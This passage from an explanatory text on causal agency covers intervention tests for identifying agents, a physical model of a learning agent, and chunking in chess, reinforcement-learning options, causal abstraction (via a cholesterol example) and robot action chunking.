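Choosing left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the mouse should go right.

Now the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances trade places, and the mouse should go left. The same happens if they leave the cheese alone and make the floor so odd that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four (p = 0.25). The advantage of choosing right is

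(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at first and −0.4 after either change. If they make both changes, it is 0.4 again, and the mouse should go back to choosing right. A smaller change may show nothing. With q = 0.6 the mouse should still go right, since that works 55% of the time, so an experimenter who tried only this change could mistake the mouse for a rock.

The mouse must also have a way to find out about the change. If the experimenters move the cheese once, without warning, they learn nothing about whether the mouse would adapt. They have to keep the new arrangement for many trials, so that the mouse has time to learn, and then see what it does.

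The mouse might change its response for some other reason, such as the ice making its feet cold, so the procedure includes a second check. The experimenters make the mouse's choice have no effect, perhaps with a conveyor belt that carries the mouse to a random side whatever it chooses. If the mouse was choosing a side to get the cheese, it now has no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. A similar check separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse gets cheese equally often on either side, it stops caring how slippery the floor is, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

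By this test, a robot whose policy stays fixed after training generally isn't an agent. The training process is, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Likewise, the thermostat wasn't an agent, but its engineers were. Some trained systems do pass, such as the network that learned to experiment on unfamiliar causal graphs. Its training had finished, but what it did in each round still depended on what it learned from its experiments about the effects of its actions.

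Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the agents and their goals. Every agent must respond in the best possible way to every change, which real mice don't always do, and the experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they like. With weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also report some that aren't there.

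The result also depends on which variables the experimenters include. In a summary of their work, Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program with two parts. A "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" follows the critic's advice. If someone changes how actions lead to reward while holding the critic's rule fixed, the actor does not change, because it responds only to the advice. If the critic's rule is not held fixed, the critic does change, because it learns to predict the reward. The procedure therefore finds two agents in one program. A reader of the summary replied that the program is better described as a single agent, with the critic's predictions as part of how it decides.

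Unlike a Markov blanket, this test uses interventions, so it can distinguish a mouse from a vacuum flask. But the experimenters who move the cheese stand outside the mouse's world, as Alexei stands outside his game. They can use the test to find agents in a system they control, but Emmy can't use it to find out where she ends. A mouse can also pass the test without explicit reasoning, since it could learn which way to go by trial and error, without representing the ice.

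### An agent made of sensors, actuators and heat

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, ask what the simplest physical thing with a causal point of view would be like. They describe an agent that isn't human and obeys the ordinary laws of physics, in order to answer Woodward's objection that, if theories explain causation through agents, there would be no causes without human beings.

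The agent has a sensor, an actuator, a learning machine and a source of energy. Here, the direction of energy flow determines whether something is a sensor or an actuator. The outside world does work on a sensor, as light does when it strikes a detector, and an actuator does work on the outside world. This gives the sensing and acting parts of a boundary a physical meaning that they don't have in a Markov blanket.

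The learning machine works much like the circuit for eye movements, with the difference that it can correct itself:

1. The actuator does something and leaves a record.
2. A copy of the record goes to an emulator, which predicts what the sensor will register.
3. The sensor registers what actually happens.
4. A comparator measures the difference, and the emulator adjusts to make it smaller next time.

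When the machine's predictions are good enough, it contains a model of how its actions affect what it senses. A hoverfly that learned this way could adapt to its twisted head.

None of these parts can run backwards. After each use, the sensor and the actuator have to return to a ready state, which takes energy and gives off heat. Learning gives off heat too, because the machine's responses become less random and its surroundings must become more disordered to compensate. So the agent can exist only with a supply of usable energy, and it can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. Evans and colleagues think this is why agents take causes to come before their effects. Their explanation relies on the physics of anything that can act and learn, rather than on the order in which people deliberate and decide, as Fernandes's did.

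An agent's equipment also shapes its point of view. An agent whose only actuator is a lamp and whose only sensor is a light detector will learn only about causes that involve light. A microscope or thermometer extends what an agent can detect, but its output must still be something the agent's own senses can register. Agents with the same equipment should arrive at nearly the same causal model, whatever their histories, and Evans and colleagues hold that this agreement makes causal claims objective. They accept that agents in another part of the universe, where disorder increased in the opposite direction of time, would disagree with us about which events are the causes.

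The model answers the complaint about human beings well, since nothing in it is human. It explains less convincingly how an agent learns causes. The emulator learns whatever relation holds between the actuator's records and the sensor's, and confounding can affect that relation too. If a machine fished in the east bay mainly on calm mornings, its emulator would learn to predict good catches there, even if the calm weather was the cause. Every comparison would confirm the prediction as long as the machine kept fishing there mainly on calm mornings.

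## How does grouping details into larger units change what an agent has to know?

Besides deciding where an agent ends, we choose how finely to describe what it sees and does. Lange and Kording describe a broken vase in two ways. In one, the energy of the fall turns into stress where the vase hits the floor, and cracks spread through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked it off the shelf. An owner who wants her next vase to survive can use the second description, because a vase that falls off a shelf will usually break however its molecules are arranged.

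### Chess positions and practised movements

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) tested how well three players, from a novice to a master, remembered chess positions. The players saw a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it. In experiments like this, masters put back nearly all of about 24 pieces from a real game, good amateurs about half, and novices about eight. When the researchers arranged the same pieces at random, players at every level put back only three or four.

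Chess masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remember each group as one *chunk*, so their advantage isn't simply a better memory. Chase and Simon located the chunks by looking for long pauses as players rebuilt a board from memory. In a second task, players copied a board that stayed in view, and the researchers treated the pieces a player placed between glances at it as a group. A player who can hold six chunks in mind remembers six pieces if each chunk is a single piece, but 24 if each contains four.

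In later experiments, strong players still did slightly better than weak ones on random boards. A common estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks. Players remember real positions better than their mirror images, although swapping left and right doesn't change which pieces attack which. This suggests that a chunk records a correlation (which pieces usually stand together on which squares) rather than how the pieces affect one another.

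Practised movements form chunks too. The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that a pianist can make up to 16 finger strokes a second, which leaves too little time to feel one stroke before starting the next. So she must start a whole run of notes as one act. This saves her from choosing each stroke separately, but if a key sticks, her fingers will play the next few notes anyway.

*Learning Patterns and Abstractions from Perceptual Sequences* (2025) examines how people group items in a sequence into units, using tasks in which they press the key that matches each cue on a screen. If A, B and C often appear in that order, someone who treats ABC as one unit can prepare for B and C as soon as A appears. People may form such units even if the task contains none. In one experiment, a computer chose each cue at random, with odds that depended only on the previous cue, but some pairs came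 up so often that participants could learn to treat them as units.

### Planning from door to door

In 1999 the computer scientists Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh precisely defined chunks of action, which they called *options*. An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. For example, a robot's "go to the door" option may start anywhere in the room, moves the robot one square closer at each step, and stops at the door. Unlike the pianist's run of notes, an option can respond to what happens along the way, because its policy can choose each step based on the current situation.

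Suppose four rooms, each three squares by three, form a larger square, with a one-square door in the middle of each wall between neighbouring rooms. The north door joins the two upper rooms, the south door the two lower rooms, the west door the two left-hand rooms, and the east door the two right-hand rooms. A robot starts in the top-left corner of the grid, and its charger is in the top-right corner of the lower right-hand room.

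The grid has 40 squares. With four possible moves from each, a robot that plans one step at a time may need to know the results of 160 moves. To plan this trip with options, it needs only six facts:

| From | Option | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to the north door | 4 |
| Start | Go to the west door | 4 |
| North door | Go to the east door | 4 |
| West door | Go to the south door | 4 |
| East door | Go to the charger | 2 |
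| South door | Go to the charger | 4 |

The route through the north and east doors takes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 steps, and the route through the west and south doors takes 12, so the robot should start with the north door. Sutton, Precup and Singh used a similar grid of four rooms, in which planning with options spread room by room instead of square by square.

In general, the value of being in situation s is

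V(s) = max_o [ r(s, o) + Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ],

where r(s, o) is the total reward the agent expects while option o runs, and p(s′ | s, o) is the chance that the option stops in situation s′. (If later rewards count for less, p also shrinks with the time the option takes.) These numbers form a transition model with larger actions. They are still causal knowledge, since they give the results of choosing each option, but they leave out everything between the doors.

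That omission matters when conditions change. Suppose someone mops the upper right-hand room, so that moving onto each of its squares takes twice as long. The path from the north door to the east door crosses three of those squares, so it now takes as long as 7 steps, and the whole route takes as long as 13. The robot should go by the west door instead. It could work this out if it knew each step of the route, but its six facts don't include which squares an option crosses, so it would have to cross the wet floor to find out.

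Sutton, Precup and Singh also showed that an agent with accurate values does at least as well if it can abandon an option midway whenever switching to another would be better. But to know when to switch, it needs values for the squares in the middle, which the grouping had let it ignore.

### A number that nobody can simply set

Agents group variables as well as actions. A total cholesterol test adds together several kinds of cholesterol, including LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used changing total cholesterol as an example of an *ambiguous* manipulation.

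Suppose total cholesterol is just LDL plus HDL, and a patient has an LDL level of 130 and an HDL level of 50, for a total of 180. Her risk of heart disease is 10%. Every extra 10 units of LDL raise that risk by 1 percentage point, and every extra 10 units of HDL lower it by 1 point. A drug that raises her LDL to 170 brings her total to 220 and her risk to 14%. A drug that raises her HDL to 90 brings her to the same total but lowers her risk to 6%. So setting her total to 220 has no definite effect unless we also specify how much LDL and HDL each change.

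The total can still be useful for forecasting. If three-quarters of people with a total of 220 have the first combination and a quarter have the second, 12% of them will get heart disease, and an insurer who knows only the total can use that figure. But P(disease | do(total = 220)) has no single value. This differs from the barometer case, where P(storm | do(reading = low)) had one value and the fisherman used the wrong number for it.

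Researchers who don't know that a variable has parts could run two careful trials of "raising cholesterol" and get opposite results. Spirtes and Scheines thought that hidden structure like this might help explain why some experiments don't repeat, and why experiments and observational studies sometimes disagree. (Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL itself may protect people less than doctors once thought. But the total would be ambiguous even if HDL did nothing.)

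### When a summary is safe to act on

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) gives the usual condition for a sound grouping. Intervening on the details and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. If x is a setting of the details and τ is the rule that summarises them,

τ(result of do(x)) = result of do(τ(x)).

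When this holds for every intervention the agent may make, the coarse model is a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one. Air pressure, for example, summarises the motions of countless molecules, and any arrangement with the same pressure moves a barometer's needle by about the same amount.

Total cholesterol fails the test because a coarse model can give only one risk for a total of 220, while the detailed model gives 14% for the first drug and 6% for the second. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) measures this error as the largest disagreement over all the interventions considered. If the coarse model uses the insurer's 12%, it is off by 2 percentage points for the first drug and 6 for the second, so its error is 6. The lowest possible error for these two drugs is 4, which the coarse model reaches by using 10%.

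A different summary, LDL minus HDL, would work because the risk in this example depends only on that difference. The difference starts at 80. If the doctor brings it to 120, the risk becomes 14% whether she raises LDL by 40, lowers HDL by 40, or raises LDL by 20 and lowers HDL by 20. But if she also cared about an illness that only LDL affects, she would need both numbers again. Whether a grouping is sound therefore depends on which outcomes the agent cares about.

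Whether grouping details works also depends on what the agent can do. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) summarises an object's speed, height and mass by its energy. This works only if nobody can change the mass by itself. For example, a 1 kg ball moving at 4 metres per second and a 4 kg ball moving at 2 metres per second both have 8 joules of kinetic energy. If someone changed both masses to 2 kg without changing the speeds, the first ball would have 16 joules and the second 4, so we couldn't predict a ball's new energy from its original energy alone.

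Some interventions only partly determine a summary, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) notes. Holding LDL at 170, for example, doesn't fix total cholesterol, because HDL can still vary. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes interventions on a single detail that have no counterpart in the coarse model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) is about finding groupings automatically, but it still starts from a set of allowed interventions on the details and derives the coarse interventions from that set.

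Grouping reduces how much an agent has to keep track of, but somebody must know, or find out by experiment, that the ignored details make no difference. A robot with a camera also has to form the groups itself. Kori and Russo give the example of a robot that pushes blocks around a table and sees only pixels. They don't assume a causal graph of the pixels. The robot first has to group the pixels into things such as a red block, a blue block and a gripper, and then learn how these affect one another.

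### Robots that move before they look again

Most robots that learn by imitating people now use *action chunking*. The robot looks at the scene once, produces a sequence of movements, and carries out some or all of it before looking again, sometimes as much as a second later.

Grouping actions into chunks slows an agent's reactions. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) notes that the later actions in a chunk rest on increasingly outdated information. According to *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025), tasks with noisy sensors or uncertain physics, such as fitting a peg into a hole, need shorter chunks. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the best chunk length to how well the agent can predict what comes next.

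*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) shows the trade-off with a row of 11 positions. A demonstrator moves along the row one position at a time but pauses for several steps in the middle. A learner that looks before every action and sees only its current position can't tell how long it has been waiting. When every move worked, learners that carried out ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of moves failed, learners that carried out five actions at a time came closest to the demonstration, and when 40% failed, learners that looked before every action came closest.

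Large models also take time to plan, and the world can change while they do. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) have a robot plan its next chunk of movements while it carries out the current one. The robot treats the movements it will make before the new plan is ready as fixed, and plans the rest to fit them. It could light a match even with planning delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

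### Why looking more often can make a robot worse

Robots that learn by imitation often do worse when they look more frequently. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. A robot that has seen only good demonstrations hasn't learned what to do after a mistake, so making a new plan may enlarge its error. But while it carries out a chunk, a series of actions planned in advance, the error may shrink by itself, for instance because a motor controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position.

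In a simplified version, suppose every new plan makes an error five times as large, and the error then shrinks by 20% per step. If the robot replans at every step, the error grows by a factor of 5 × 0.8 = 4 each time. If it carries out ten steps per plan, the factor is 5 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.54, and the error dies away. A chunk of ℓ steps is long enough if 5 × 0.8^ℓ is below 1, which means

ℓ > log 5 / log 1.25 ≈ 7.2,

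so eight steps will do.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. If errors shrink at a steady rate on their own and the robot carries out long enough chunks, its total error stays in proportion to its error in imitating the expert, however long the task. Without chunks, errors can grow exponentially with task length. But chunking fails when errors grow on their own, as when someone balances a broom on one hand. In that case, the demonstrations must also include recoveries, which researchers can get by adding small random disturbances to the expert's movements.

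Errors don't seem to shrink by themselves very often. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly altered one movement of a simulated robot arm in 12 tasks and followed the resulting error for 24 steps. In every dataset, the error clearly shrank, by at least half, for fewer than 6% of starting points. It at least doubled for between 3% and 31% of them, and neither was clear for the rest. Letting the robot replan at every step often stopped the growth but rarely made the error shrink. So the theorem explains how chunking *can* help, but these robots probably also benefit for other reasons.

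One of those reasons is memory. People pause, hesitate and realign objects, but most robots that imitate them see only the last frame or two. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a robot that hovers over a table leg, repeating the approach it learned, and never picks the leg up. A chunk would carry it through to the grasp. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrators with programs that used only what the robot could see, robots trained on enough demonstrations did best when they looked at every step. Robots with longer memories also did best, or nearly so, when they looked at every step or two, even if they had learned from people.

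A robot can sometimes succeed without chunks or a long memory. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) had a robot choose a new action at every step, but from a picture several steps old. It succeeded in 94.0% of attempts across 90 simulated tasks, compared with 89.2% for chunks and 68.9% for single actions based on the latest picture. In one task, the demonstrators paused at a drawer handle before pulling it. The latest picture doesn't show how long the arm has been there, but an older one may show it still arriving.

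Using old pictures didn't work as well as using chunks on every task. On a tool-hanging task, the delayed robot succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% with chunks. Lazzati and colleagues think the remaining advantage of chunks comes from learning to predict each action from many different earlier moments, which has much the same effect as combining several predictors.

### Is correlation enough inside a chunk?

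In the drawer task, the demonstrator's plan is a hidden variable that influences both the pause and the pull. A chunk copies the resulting correlation between movements without representing the plan. This suggests that, inside a chunk, an agent may need to know only which movement usually comes next. It may need to know what its actions bring about only when it chooses between chunks, as the robot in the four rooms did.

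An experiment by Liu and colleagues contains both a case where this works and one where it fails. A simulated robot that had learned from demonstrations pushed a T-shaped block to a target, while the researchers added random disturbances to its movements. Its success rates were:

| Size of disturbance | Carries out a chunk before looking | Looks at every step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 48.9% |
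| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% |

Without disturbances, the block moves much as it did in the demonstrations, so the movements that came next in the demonstrations are usually still right. A given chunk of movements, started from a given position, then has a fairly definite result, and the robot can ignore the steps in between. With disturbances, the result depends on what happens along the way, so the chunk, like total cholesterol, leaves out details that affect the outcome. Following the chunk to the end then works far less often, and looking at every step works better.

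But looking at every step doesn't give the robot more causal knowledge, because it uses the same trained policy in both columns. It gains feedback, which also lets a fielder catch a ball without knowing how the wind affects it. The experiment also doesn't show that the robot uses causal knowledge between chunks, because it chooses each new chunk by imitation. The four-room robot does need causal knowledge, because it has to compare routes that nobody has demonstrated.

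Feedback helps only if the agent corrects its errors in the right direction. When people reached for a target under mirror-reversed feedback, their corrections increased their errors, and the same would happen to a robot if someone swapped its left and right controls. So to cope with disturbances inside a chunk, an agent's policy must at least encode which way each correction will move the result. This is a small piece of causal information, though the agent doesn't have to represent it separately or reason about it.
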